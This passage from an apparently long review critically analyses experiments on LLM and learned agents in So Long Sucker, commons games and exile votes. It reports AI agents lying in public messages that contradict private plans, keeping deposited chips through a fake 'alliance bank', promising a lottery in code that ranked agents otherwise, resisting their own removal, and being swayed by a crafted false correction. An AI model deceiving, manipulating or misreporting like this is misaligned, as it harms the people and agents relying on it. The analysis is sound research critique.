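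Burnett also repeats a legend that John Nash abandoned an alliance with the computer scientist John McCarthy mid-game. Nash couldn't see why McCarthy was upset, since anyone could have calculated that he would have to do it. McCarthy spent the rest of the game making sure that Nash lost. If agents hold grudges too, one might rescue a player it would rather see eliminated, to avoid making an enemy.

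### Does winning require betrayal?

The game's designers wrote only that reneging on an agreement "may be" to a player's advantage at some point. Popular descriptions make a stronger claim. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a study of language models self-published online in January 2026, presents betrayal as a requirement for winning. The February follow-up, *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game. Then We Let Humans Play Against Them*, calls it "mathematically required".

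The winner has to outlast everyone else, including former allies, but can do so without anyone breaking a promise. One legal game is enough to prove this. Suppose four players agree to move in a fixed order and to start a new pile with every chip. Nobody captures anything, so nobody has a prisoner to give. When all the chips are on the table, the fourth player passes the move to the first, who can't play and drops out. The move returns to the fourth player, who can't play either and drops out, and then to the third, who had passed it to the fourth. The third also drops out, and the second player wins without anyone having broken the agreement.

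Good players wouldn't play like this, because three of them could see that they were going to lose. Still, the example shows that betrayal isn't mathematically required. Skilled play at the end of the game needn't involve it either. De Carufel and Jerade's *So Long Sucker* analyses endgames with two players and two colours left, and shows when one player can force a win without any donations, and so without making or breaking a promise. The result doesn't cover the earlier stages, where De Carufel and Jerade consider deals necessary for progress.

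A player can turn on an ally without deceiving them. A commenter on *So Long Sucker*, the author's LessWrong post about the January study, suggests that players could offer deals that openly include some probability of betrayal. Researchers should therefore count eliminations, broken promises and lies separately, since a player can eliminate another without breaking a promise or lying.

### Four language models play for the win

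The January study tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, all released in 2025. The four models played 146 games against one another, and four copies of Gemini played another 16 among themselves, for a total of 162 games and 15,736 decisions. The author varied the length of the games by giving each player 3, 5 or 7 chips. Games with 3 chips per player lasted about 17 turns, and those with 7 about 54.

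The headline result is a reversal. GPT-OSS won 67% of the short games but only 10% of the long ones, while Gemini went from 9% to 90%. But this comparison mixes two kinds of game. Apart Research's *Deception Scales*, a summary of the 146 mixed games, separates those in which the models could talk from those played in silence:

| Model | 3 chips, silent | 3 chips, talking | 7 chips, silent | 7 chips, talking |
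| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.3% | 34.9% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.4% | 32.6% | 20% | 10% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.7% | 16.3% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.6% | 16.3% | 0% | 0% |

The headline result compares short silent games with long talking ones. When the models could talk, Gemini and GPT-OSS won short games about equally often. Gemini did better in long games than in short ones whether or not the models could talk, which supports that part of the finding, but the number of games is small. *SLS-Bench v1*, a ranking from the same project, lists 43 games with 3 chips and 10 with 7 chips, and the percentages in each column of the table fit those totals. On those totals, Gemini's 70% and 90% are 7 and 9 wins out of 10.

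Gemini may simply be better at long games. It won 7 of 10 without talking, when it couldn't persuade anyone, and its two extra wins with talking could easily be chance. The January write-up instead attributes its success to manipulation that builds up over many turns. The February follow-up credits the 70% win rate to the fake institutions that Gemini invented, but in Apart Research's table that is its rate without talking.

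### The "alliance bank"

The best-known of these institutions is Gemini's "alliance bank". Gemini offered to hold other players' chips for safekeeping and promised to return them once the board was clear. It later announced that the bank was closed and kept the chips.

Under the 1964 rules, players could only deposit prisoners, because they couldn't give away chips of their own colour. Prisoners are also the only chips that can save a player, so a bank that collects them leaves the depositors unable to rescue one another. A depositor who runs out of chips then depends on the banker. The write-up's closest example of a refusal comes from one such game, which Gemini went on to win. Gemini told Yellow that it had no chips and no prisoners, and that the bank was closed.

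It is hard to tell how common this was. The write-up counts 23 mentions of an "alliance bank", but chips weren't necessarily deposited each time, and one game can contain several mentions. Apart Research also gives 23 as the number of alliance proposals Gemini made, so the two summaries may describe the same count in different ways. Neither shows how many chips Gemini took or returned.

The study's measures of deception have similar problems. It counts 237 "gaslighting phrases" from Gemini, made up of "look at the board" (89), "obviously" (67), "as promised" (45) and "you're hallucinating" (36). An honest player could use any of these. A player might naturally write "as promised" when handing over a chip they owe, and someone who has misread the board may need to be told so.

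The models could also write notes that the other players couldn't see. The study reports 107 cases in which these notes contradicted a public message. In one, Gemini planned to eliminate Yellow with Blue's help and then betray Blue, while telling Yellow that they could both win. This is good evidence of a lie, because only one player can win. The total is less reliable, because Apart Research attributes nine of the 107 contradictions to GPT-OSS, which never used the private notes.

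### Four copies of Gemini take turns

When Gemini played against three copies of itself, the copies no longer talked about the bank. They talked instead about a "rotation protocol", a plan to take turns fairly, which they mentioned 377 times in 16 games. One copy congratulated the others on starting five piles and all still being friends. Each seat won about a quarter of the games.

The author concludes that Gemini cooperates with players it expects to return the favour and exploits those it sees as weak. The games don't rule out a simpler explanation. If one copy suggests a rotation, the other three are likely to find it reasonable and repeat it, because they are the same model. This would produce a lot of cooperative talk without any judgement about how strong the others are. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could have Gemini play against strong opponents that are not copies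 of itself, or against copies told to play badly.

Identical players should win equally often even if they all cheat, so the even win rates don't show that the copies were fair to one another. Taking turns doesn't prevent elimination either. If the copies never capture a pile, they all run out of chips with no prisoners to give, and three of them drop out in quick succession. If they do capture piles, someone must eventually refuse a rescue. In both cases, the number of times they mention rotation doesn't show how they treated a player with no chips.

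### What the study leaves uncounted

The published results contain win rates and phrase counts but no gift or refusal rates. The closest figures are in SLS-Bench v1, which reports 55 promises and 39 trades per game for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, in 14 pilot games. Trades are exchanges, so they can't be counted as gifts. The planned second version of the benchmark will add promises, trades and broken deals, but not refusals.

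The author writes on LessWrong that the code logs everything, so someone could count the refusals without running new games. They would need to find every turn on which a player without chips received the move, list the players who held prisoners, and check whether any of them gave one. They should also record whether the player asked for help and whether anyone had promised it. Splitting the results by the number of players left would show whether the models become less willing to give as the game nears its end.

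A researcher would have to check that the agent understood the position before interpreting such a refusal. In the LessWrong discussion, a person who had played against Kimi K2 complained that it kept "hallucinating about who had what" and that it claimed players were out when everyone was still in. The author agreed that Kimi had trouble keeping track of the game. Other people who tried the public version reported that agents announced captures and then didn't make them. One of these people got stuck when the game asked for a donation and none of the options worked.

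These complaints come from games with a human player, so they don't show how often the models misread the board in the January games. SLS-Bench v1 reports that 91 to 98% of the models' tool calls, the commands through which they act, were valid. With an average of 94 decisions per mixed game, that would mean roughly two to eight failed commands per game. A valid command can still come from a mistaken view of the board, as when an agent wrongly thinks Yellow has three chips left and so has no reason to give it one.

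The follow-up also suggests that the models weren't very good at the game. In 605 completed games with one human and three AI players, the human won 88.4%, leaving the AI players an average of 3.9% each. Gemini 3 Flash's win rate fell to 3.7%, about the same as that average, though the author takes the fall as a sign that its deception fails against people. The human players also chose to play and to finish, and only about a tenth of the sessions ended in a completed game.

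### Agents that learn the game from scratch

A learned agent can't draw on stories about alliances and betrayal, so in principle it is a useful comparison. Sharan and Adak trained three kinds, all variants of the deep Q-network. Like the agents in Gathering, they choose moves by estimated reward. Sharan and Adak's version of the game gives each player five chips and allows at most six piles. All four players share one network and learn from the same pool of past moves.

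The agents learned to play more legally, but not necessarily to win. Sharan and Adak describe a payoff that goes only to the winner, yet the reward formula they give for training depends on legal moves and speed. With their settings, the reward for a legal move at step *t* is

*r* = min(5, 83.3/*t*)

and an illegal move costs a fixed penalty, apparently 5 points. A legal move therefore earns the full 5 points for the first 16 steps and about 1.4 points by step 61. Nothing in this formula rewards an agent for eliminating a rival or for keeping one in the game.

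After about 2,000 games, the trained agents' scores settled at 100 to 120 points per game. Players that moved at random averaged about −9 over the whole experiment. The trained agents still made illegal moves, although the program was supposed to block them. Sharan and Adak call these moves occasional, but judging by the scores, they were probably fairly frequent. Under the formula, a 61-step game without illegal moves would earn about 190 points, and each illegal move loses 6 to 10 points compared with a legal one. If the formula covers the whole reward, agents scoring 100 to 120 points made roughly ten illegal moves per game.

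To study rescue with learned agents, researchers would have to put donations back into the game and reward the agents for winning. An agent trained that way might learn that saving a weak rival can help it win. If it did, researchers could rule out kindness learned from training text as the reason for the rescue.

### What a refusal can show about generosity

Refusing is often good play when only one player can win, so a refusal in So Long Sucker is poor evidence of selfishness. This is clearest when two players are left. If Blue must move but has no chips, and Red holds a prisoner, Red wins at once by refusing. Giving Blue the prisoner would throw away a certain win, so it would suggest either remarkable generosity or a failure to understand the rules. With four players left, as in the example above, a player can just as easily make a gift to get something in return.

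The choices of a player who can no longer win are more informative. Under the 1964 rules, it makes no difference whether a loser drops out second or third, so a doomed player with a spare prisoner can save someone without hurting its own chances. If it refuses, it must have another reason. It may, for example, hold a grudge, prefer one of the remaining players or have misread the position. The researcher would have to show that the player was doomed and knew it.

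This test depends on the scoring. De Carufel and Jerade describe Hofstra's version, a variant in which the first player to drop out gets 1 point, the next gets 2, and so on up to 4 for the winner. Every elimination guarantees the remaining players at least one more point. Even a player with no hope of winning gains from letting someone else drop out first, so refusing to rescue another player is ordinary self-interest again.

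The game also tests whether agents keep their promises. If Red promises Yellow a chip in exchange for a move, gets the move and then refuses, Red has broken its word, whatever its reasons. This shows how reliable an agent is when it can gain by lying, but not whether it would share food with a neighbour in a game that both could survive.

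## Shared stocks that can collapse

A player can also leave the others without food by taking too much from a shared supply, even if it never refuses or attacks anyone. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this for LLM agents, GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which several later studies build on.

### One month on the lake

Five copies of one model fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent decides privately how much to catch, and the simulation carries out all the catches at once. The agents then learn what each of them took and can talk. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and nobody can fish again. A run lasts up to 12 months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

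If the lake holds *h* tons and the agents catch *x* tons between them, the next month starts with 2(*h* − *x*) tons. The stock doesn't shrink as long as

2(*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*, or *x* ≤ *h*/2

The group can therefore catch half the fish each month. In a full lake that is 50 tons, or 10 per agent. The table shows what happens when agents take more:

| Catches from a full lake | Tons left | Tons next month | Sustainable catch per agent next month |
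| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 each | 50 | 100 | 10 |
| One takes 20, the others 10 | 40 | 80 | 8 |
| 15 each | 25 | 50 | 5 |
| 20 each | 0 | 0 | None |

An agent can gain by overfishing once if the others help refill the lake. In the second row, the group can refill it in one month if everyone then catches 6 tons instead of 10. The agent that took 20 tons gained 10 and gives up 4, for a net gain of 6, while each of the others loses 4.

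Agents in GovSim don't need fish to stay in the game. The survival rate that Piatti and colleagues report is the share of runs in which the stock lasted all 12 months, so a low rate means that many groups depleted their lakes, not that agents let one another starve.

### How the models of 2024 did

Each model played 15 runs, five in each version. GPT-4o kept the stock going in 8 runs (53.3%), Claude 3 Opus in 7 (46.7%), GPT-4 Turbo in 6 (40%), Qwen 110B in 3 (20%) and GPT-4 in 1 (6.7%). The other eight models in the main results never did. The top three are separated by only one run each, so their order could easily be due to chance.

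Most failures came very early. Every run with Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Haiku ended after one month because the agents had caught all the fish in the lake, an average of exactly 20 tons each. If they had held back, each agent could have caught 120 tons over the year.

Piatti and colleagues think most models couldn't work out the long-term effects of their catches. The models that were better at calculating a sustainable catch in separate tests also kept their lakes going for longer. This correlation supports the explanation but doesn't prove that this skill made the difference, because larger models tend to be better at most things. Even an agent that calculates perfectly has a reason to take what it can if it expects the others to empty the lake.

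These results are now mainly of historical interest. The closest thing to an update is Rehm's fishery, which is based on GovSim but adds the need for agents to eat. It tested eight newer models, none of them among the largest of 2026. In the easy version, groups that could not make rules still failed nearly half the time.

### Talking, and asking "what if everyone did that?"

Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion for the four models that had kept the stock from collapsing in more than 10% of runs. Without discussion, agents overused the resource by 22% (21% in the paper's introduction). In most conversations, the agents had agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable catch.

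The overuse percentages, however, are hard to take literally. Piatti and colleagues define overuse as the percentage of catches above the sustainable level. The Llama 3 70B groups emptied the lake in the first month with almost equal catches, so nearly every agent must have taken far more than 10 tons, yet their reported overuse is only 38.7%. The comparison between talking and silent groups may still be sound.

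Talk also had limits when one agent didn't share the group's aims. In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximize its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The stock lasted the full year in 33.3% of runs, down from 53.3%, and the average total catch per agent fell from 66 tons to 35. In one run, the others talked the newcomer into catching less. They had no other way to stop it because GovSim doesn't let agents exile each other, though later versions do.

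The other intervention, universalization, comes from moral philosophy and means judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone takes more than a given amount, the shared resource will shrink next month. On average, the stock then lasted four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units. They left out Claude 3 Opus because of its cost, and two cases that already had the maximum survival time.

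The agent also learns from this sentence that the limit is 10 tons when the lake is full, which it may have been unable to work out. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the intervention as helping agents that can't predict the consequences of their actions. If so, the number may matter more than the moral question. A researcher could separate the two effects by giving some agents only the number and asking others only to imagine everyone doing the same.

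### Overuse or a real shortage?

*Draining the Energy Commons* changes only how fast a shared electricity reserve refills, to separate overuse from a real shortage. Four copies of a model each need 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and produce a surplus of 7.25 kWh by day. Even if they store all of the surplus, the group is 11 kWh short each night. They can draw on the reserve, which holds up to 60 kWh and starts half full.

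The reserve regrows each day by

*r* · *S* · (1 − *S*/60)

where *S* is the energy in it and *r* is the regrowth rate. It regrows fastest when half full. At the lowest rate in the main experiment, 0.611, it gains 9.17 kWh a day at 30 kWh, about 5.1 at 10 kWh, and nothing when empty. Draining it therefore costs the group both the stock and the future regrowth.

The researchers tested GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Grok 4.3 in ten runs per condition. The table shows how far the reserve fell below the level at which it grows fastest, as a proportion of that level, averaged over 24 rounds. A score of 0 means the reserve never fell below that level.

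| Most the reserve can regrow per day | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Grok 4.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13.75 kWh, more than the 11 needed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 kWh, exactly enough | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10 kWh | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

The top row shows that the prompt doesn't make agents drain the reserve regardless of conditions. In the bottom row, the reserve became practically empty in 29 of the 30 runs, although the shortage was small. The group needed 11 kWh a night and the reserve could replace 9.17 kWh. Before allowing for wear on the reserve, each agent therefore had to do without about 0.46 kWh, less than 5% of its nightly demand. The planner calculation confirms that the group could have kept the reserve going.

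The agents had little to help them coordinate, since they couldn't talk or see how much the others had taken. The prompt told each agent to protect its own supply, but it also warned that heavy use could reduce what was available later. No agent dropped out when the reserve was empty, because the utility grid supplied the rest.

The study describes the agents as behaving like impatient players. By its calculations, self-interested players would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before, but at 90% they would drain it about as badly as the agents did. But a patient player would also act this way if they thought each round had a 10% chance of being the last, and so expected about ten rounds. The agents didn't know that the game would last 24 rounds, so they may have been guessing at its length. Telling them how many rounds remained would test this.

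### Why larger groups do worse

The whole group shares the damage from overuse, so a player in a larger group bears a smaller part of the damage it causes. In Willis and colleagues' game, a player who takes a double portion once gains 2 units. It then loses about 0.7 units over the later rounds in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64 with a proportionally larger stock.

Willis and colleagues asked each of their three models for strategies with either a collective or a selfish attitude, then put the strategies in groups of 4 to 256 players. Groups of only collective strategies by Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 Mini did well at every size. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies did well in groups of four whatever the mix of attitudes, but with 64 players, even an all-collective group reached only about half of the possible welfare.

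They also simulated 512 users who could copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. After 2,000 generations, groups of four achieved 91% of the possible welfare in the common-pool game, and 56% of users had chosen the collective attitude. Groups of 64 achieved 15% of the possible welfare, and only 19% of users had chosen the collective attitude. When groups are small, a few all-collective ones can do so well that other users copy their members, but all-collective groups of 64 rarely form by chance.

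This experiment shows which instructions spread when people copy success, but it doesn't show which attitude the models would adopt by themselves. Its groups had at most 64 members, so the "hundreds" in the paper's title refers to the population size and to the separate tests with groups of 256.

### Fishing without knowing the rules

GovSim's agents know how quickly the fish multiply, but in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) withhold the payoff rules, partly to stop models from reciting textbook solutions. Each agent chooses how hard to fish, and its catch depends on its effort and the current stock. It uses up a fixed amount each round and starves if its savings fall below zero. It can learn how much fishing the lake can bear only from its own results and those of a few others. Agents can also give up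 some of their own payoff to punish one another, and each round they vote on a shared rule written in ordinary language.

Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, for up to 50 rounds. They gave agents an altruistic starting belief, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible while fish are abundant. Some groups mixed the two. When the fish regrew slowly, groups of the three larger models lasted longer with altruistic beliefs, while groups of the smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting beliefs. Most differences between models were too small to be statistically clear.

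In a lake where fish stocks recovered quickly, some altruistic groups of smaller models caught so little that agents starved, and selfish groups often lasted longer. Leaving fish for others doesn't help them when the lake is full and everyone is short of food. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o settled on cautious rules and lasted about 30 rounds. DeepSeek-R1 adjusted its fishing more and often reached the 50-round limit.

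The survival times don't show whether the stock collapsed or an agent died, because the count stops at whichever happens first. A survival time of thirty rounds could mean that the lake was empty, or that one agent died while the lake was still healthy.

Voting helped more than watching successful neighbours. In a follow-up with three of the models, groups lasted an average of 16 rounds with neither, 18 when they could only learn from others' results, and 27 when they could only vote. GPT-4o was an exception, averaging only 17 rounds with voting alone. Voting gives agents an agreed rule to coordinate on, whereas agents that copy a neighbour with a large catch may be copying overfishing.

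Gupta and colleagues tested removing punishment only with simple programmed agents, whose cooperation then declined faster. Their results therefore don't show whether LLM agents need punishment to protect a stock. Punishment in this game takes savings from its target, so punishing an agent that is nearly out of food can permanently remove it from the game.

### When agents can fight over the stock

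*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* adds war to a commons game. Twenty GPT-5 Mini agents own polluting industry, clean industry and weapons. Polluting industry uses up a shared biosphere, and so do weapons if an agent has more of them than it has clean industry. If the biosphere runs out within 40 turns, everyone loses. An agent with more weapons than a neighbour can attack it and capture industry, and an agent with no industry left is eliminated.

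At the start, the 20 agents together use 100 blocks of biosphere a turn, and at that rate they would use 4,000 over the whole game. A biosphere of 6,000 blocks is therefore enough if nobody expands. A biosphere of 2,000 blocks would run out, but agents can stop the loss by converting polluting industry to clean industry.

In games that started with at least 6,000 blocks, letting agents announce their next attack cut the share of runs in which the biosphere ran out from 40% to 7%. But the share of agents still in the game at the end also fell, from 65% to 35%, which measuring only the biosphere would miss. Attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per run. Eliminating an agent doesn't automatically reduce pollution, since the attacker keeps the captured industry, but fighting destroys weapons, and weapons can also use up the biosphere.

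The 65% overstates how well the silent games went. In an earlier batch of games, an average of 55% of agents "survived" even though the biosphere ran out in 39 of 48 runs. The count must therefore include agents that were still playing when the biosphere collapsed, although under the rules they all lost.

Agents' declarations of what they would do didn't match their actions 44% of the time when the prompt didn't mention lying, and 65% of the time when it allowed lying. In most of these cases, the agent named a target and then attacked someone else or no one. At most about 2% of all declarations were promises of peace followed by an attack. Some agents may have changed their plans rather than lied, because each agent sees its neighbours' new holdings before it acts. Having agents privately record their intentions when they make declarations would help identify the lies.

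The prompt in every condition also falsely told agents that they could restore the biosphere. No group was told the truth, so the study can't show how much of the overuse came from this false belief. Telling agents how much biosphere was left did not affect whether it survived. In games that started with 10,000 blocks, informed agents ended with 57% of the biosphere left, compared with 73% for uninformed ones. According to the paper's abstract, this information reduces depletion, but the detailed results show the opposite.

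### Learned agents that guard their food

Years earlier, researchers had found a link between attacking rivals and preserving a stock in agents trained by reinforcement learning. Leibo and colleagues began with a simpler case, a game called Gathering, where an apple grows back after a fixed time however many others are left. Agents therefore can't destroy the supply, but they can compete for it, including by firing at rivals. When training changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more, especially when apples were scarce.

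Most of the conditions that counted as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent did better by being aggressive whatever the other did, but two aggressive agents did worse than two peaceful ones. Aggressive pairs mostly took turns knocking each other out, so each agent still got some time alone with the apples.

In a game designed by Perolat and colleagues, an apple is more likely to grow back if there are other apples nearby, and none grow back in a patch that is completely bare. Twelve agents gathered apples and could fire a beam that removed a rival for 25 steps. Early in training, they found no use for the beam and stopped firing it. As they became better at gathering, apples became scarce, and they learned to shoot rivals who would have taken apples they wanted. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned to use the apples much less sustainably.

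Perolat and colleagues then gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent took over a small part of the map, kept the others out, harvested it sustainably and collected more apples than they did. It had a reason to save apples for later because nobody else could take them. The other eleven lost access to that part of the stock, so the behaviour scores well on sustainability but poorly on sharing.

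Removing rivals can also protect a stock even if no agent defends a territory. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) uses a similar game and notes that hitting other players reduces how many are gathering at any moment. To separate this effect from territorial defence, a researcher could remove random agents for the same amount of time and check whether the apples last as long.

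In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Edward Hughes and colleagues gave learning agents a dislike of unequal rewards. They adapted the Fehr-Schmidt formula, which penalizes an agent for earning less or more than others. They applied it to a running average of each agent's recent rewards, because two agents rarely eat at the same moment even if they eat equally often.

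Groups of five agents played two games, Harvest and Cleanup. In Harvest, as in Perolat and colleagues' game, apples grow back only near other apples. Harvest agents that lost reward for being behind punished the ones that took more, which helped preserve the stock. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a polluted river, which takes time away from eating. Agents that lost reward for being ahead were more likely to clean, because eating while others worked put them ahead. Punishment is severe in the version of Cleanup in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, where a hit takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target, and an apple is worth only 1.

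Hughes and colleagues built a dislike of inequality into the agents' reward, so their results show what such a preference can do, but not that agents develop it. In Harvest, much of the benefit came from agents punishing others rather than giving to them.

*OpenSocialJax* (2026) adapts a harvest game for LLM agents, which would allow a closer comparison with learned agents. Five agents play for 400 steps, and an agent that is hit returns to a starting point and cannot act for 12 steps. The prompt includes two facts that learned agents have to discover by trial and error: a bare patch never regrows, and hitting another agent earns no points. An LLM agent that empties a patch is therefore less likely to have done so out of ignorance.

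### What people do with a commons

Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner ran the classic laboratory experiments on common-pool resources. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword* (1992), eight people each divided their tokens between a safe investment, which paid 5 cents a token, and a shared pool. If the group put *X* tokens in the pool, the pool paid out 23*X* − 0.25*X*² cents, split in proportion to each person's contribution.

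The group earns the most when it puts in 36 tokens, because the next one would add less than 5 cents to the total. But each person bears only part of the loss that an extra token causes, so if everyone is self-interested, each puts in 8 tokens, or 64 in total. The pool's profit over the safe investment is then 128 cents, about 40% of the possible 324.

People who couldn't talk did even worse when they had 25 tokens each, earning about 21% of the possible profit. After a single discussion they earned about 55%, and with repeated discussions about 73%, although nothing forced them to keep their agreements. Letting people fine each other without talking raised the figure to only about 37%, and most of that went on fines and the cost of imposing them. Groups that talked and chose their own system of fines earned the most, about 90% even after those costs.

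GovSim's agents also did better when they could talk, and the voting groups of Gupta and colleagues lasted longer. The effects are in a similar direction, but their sizes aren't comparable. In Ostrom, Walker and Gardner's experiment, the pool started afresh each round, so participants could waste money but couldn't destroy the stock. They also couldn't starve or be shot out of the game.

*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) studies a game in which people share a pool of money that can run out. In each round, an allocation rule hands out money from the pool, and the players decide how much to return. What they return helps refill the pool, and the game ends early if the pool is empty. One of the rules allocates money in proportion to what players contribute. In an example game under this rule, three of the four players fell into a poverty trap.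 They received too little to give much back, so they continued to receive little, and only one player was left to support the pool. The rule had almost excluded the other three, though nobody had voted them out or attacked them.

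## Votes to remove or bar a member

Groups can also exclude a member openly, by voting. They may want to punish someone who took too much, cut demand on a supply that can't feed everyone, or remove a rival in a game with only one winner.

The choice of target can help separate these motives, though a count of removal votes can't. Agents who want to punish are likely to pick the member who took too much. Agents who only want to cut demand could pick anyone, for example by drawing lots, and are likely to stop once the remaining members have enough. A player who wants to win is likely to pick a strong rival, even an honest and generous ally.

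### How a fishing group exiles a member

When the agents in Rehm's fishery can make laws, they write them as short computer programs. After each round's catch, they talk and can propose laws. The simulation tries each law on a copy of the game. If a law does something impossible, such as paying out money that doesn't exist, its author gets an error message and up to two chances to fix it. Voters then see a one-sentence summary of each working law and a list of its immediate effects. A law that wins a majority runs again every round until the group repeals it.

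Exiling a member takes one line of code that sets the agent's status to inactive. If a proposed law would do this immediately, voters see the agent's name followed by "REMOVED from the game".

Agents often proposed exile but rarely accepted it. Across the easy, middle and hard versions, groups under ordinary majority rule produced 2,171 valid proposals. About 17% would have removed someone at once, and only 1.6% of those passed, compared with 35% of the proposals to limit catches and 23% of the welfare proposals. Agents proposed 91 immediate removals even in the easy version, where the lake could feed everyone. Some of these groups had overfished, so the agents proposing removal may have wanted to punish someone, to cut demand, or both.

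In the hard version, removing one agent early on would have been enough, but 91 of the 118 bills that named victims would have removed at least two at once. Only one of those 91 passed. Agents voted for a bill 6% of the time when it would have removed them and 18% of the time when it would have spared them. Rehm concludes that agents would neither sacrifice themselves nor remove others. Some of the agents who would have been spared may also have thought that the bill removed too many.

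Only one large removal passed, in a group of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. It removed four of the five members, including its author, and three of those four voted for it. The group was the only one of the 40 under ordinary majority rule to reach the last round of the hard version with nobody starving. In a code comment, the author promised a fair lottery, but the program ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. All five had been there from the start, so their order on the list presumably decided who stayed. The voters couldn't have noticed, because they saw only the summary and the names.

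Agents also proposed exile less often when they had an alternative. In the hard version, exile bills of any kind fell from 147 to 49 when the group started with a shared treasury.

Letting one agent pass laws without a vote didn't solve the problem. All 32 exile bills became law, but only 6 of 40 groups succeeded. These groups also passed fewer laws in total than groups that voted, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vote. Removing a member early may help. All seven groups that first did so in the first three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until the seventh round or later. But the early groups may have succeeded because they were better run.

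### Do agents vote for their own removal?

Agents wrote 98% of exile bills as general rules, such as removing the newest members first, without naming anyone in the code. An agent therefore learned whom its rule would remove only when the simulation tested it. Researchers can use this to check whether agents still support their own rules after learning that they would be removed.

Agents mostly did not vote for their own bills when those bills would remove them. In the hard version, agents without extended reasoning voted for their own bill 66% of the time when it removed only others (39 of 59 votes) and 19% when it removed them as well (14 of 74). Seven of the eight models showed this gap. It was especially large for Qwen 3.5 122B, which supported its own bill 85% of the time when the bill removed a peer and 3% when it removed the agent that proposed it.

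There is little evidence for some models. GPT-5.4 Mini, for instance, wrote only five exile bills in the hard-version games that Rehm used for this comparison. A bill that removes its author also probably tends to remove more agents in total, which is another reason to vote against it. Rehm therefore ran a more controlled test that changed only the victim.

### How a short note moves the vote

In this test, each model voted on a law that would remove exactly one agent, either Blair (another member of the group) or Alex (the voter). The lake could feed everyone easily, everyone with nothing to spare, or only four agents. Rehm placed zero, one or two short notes before the ballot and collected 5,760 votes.

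The table shows how often agents voted for the removal. The first two columns of figures average over all three states of the lake.

| Note before the ballot | Removing a peer | Removing oneself | Removing oneself when the lake feeds only four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% | 33.8% |
| The rules permit removal | 49.2% | 16.7% | 41.2% |
| Resource arithmetic | 56.2% | 20.8% | 47.5% |
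| The removed agent finds other work | 51.2% | 21.2% | 42.5% |
| The removed agent will not survive | 39.6% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| Removal requires due process | 22.5% | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| Duty to the community | 56.2% | 51.2% | 91.2% |
| Duty, and finds other work | 56.2% | 51.2% | 86.2% |
| Duty, and will not survive | 50.4% | 31.7% | 73.8% |
| Self-interest | 62.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Self-interest, and finds other work | 62.1% | 12.5% | 31.2% |
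| Self-interest, and will not survive | 49.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The due-process note lowered votes to remove a peer by 28 percentage points, more than any other note, and votes fell in all eight models. It allowed removal only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. Nothing on the ballot suggested that Blair had broken a rule, so the note didn't permit the proposed law to remove Blair, but more than a fifth of the votes were still for removal. The drop is good evidence that the models follow a stated procedure, but it doesn't show that they became more concerned about Blair.

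Support for removing a peer fell by only 10 points when voters were told that the removed agent would not survive. The drop was larger in just three models: Qwen 3.5 Flash, Qwen 3.5 122B and Mistral Small 4.

A note explaining the resource arithmetic raised support for removing a peer by only 6 points. It mostly repeated what voters had already read: how many fish the lake could supply, how many the group needed and, when the lake could feed only four agents, that four were feasible and five were not. The small effect therefore doesn't show that the models ignored the arithmetic. The shortage itself had a much larger effect. In the votes without extended reasoning, support for removal was 50 points higher when the lake could feed only four agents than when it could easily feed everyone.

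The note about duty to the community mainly made agents more willing to vote for their own removal. When the lake could feed only four, such votes rose from 34% to 91%. But the note also called willingness to pass such laws a virtue and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded by the group's survival. Rehm treats the result as an upper limit on what wording can do. In the same situation, the self-interest note instead cut votes for one's own removal to 2.5%.

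In every condition, agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots. This is weak evidence of moral concern because the ballot asked about it directly. The total of 5,760 votes also overstates the evidence. Without extended reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time they saw the same ballot, so their repeated votes add almost no information.

False information could change the vote as much as any of the notes. In a small extra test, Rehm searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash remove a peer even though the lake could feed everyone. The most effective message was a fake official correction claiming that fish were fatally scarce and that the victim had agreed to leave and would receive support. Votes for removal rose from 3 to 37 out of 40. Researchers who see agents vote someone out should therefore check what the agents had been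 told about the shortage.

### Removal now or in a future crisis

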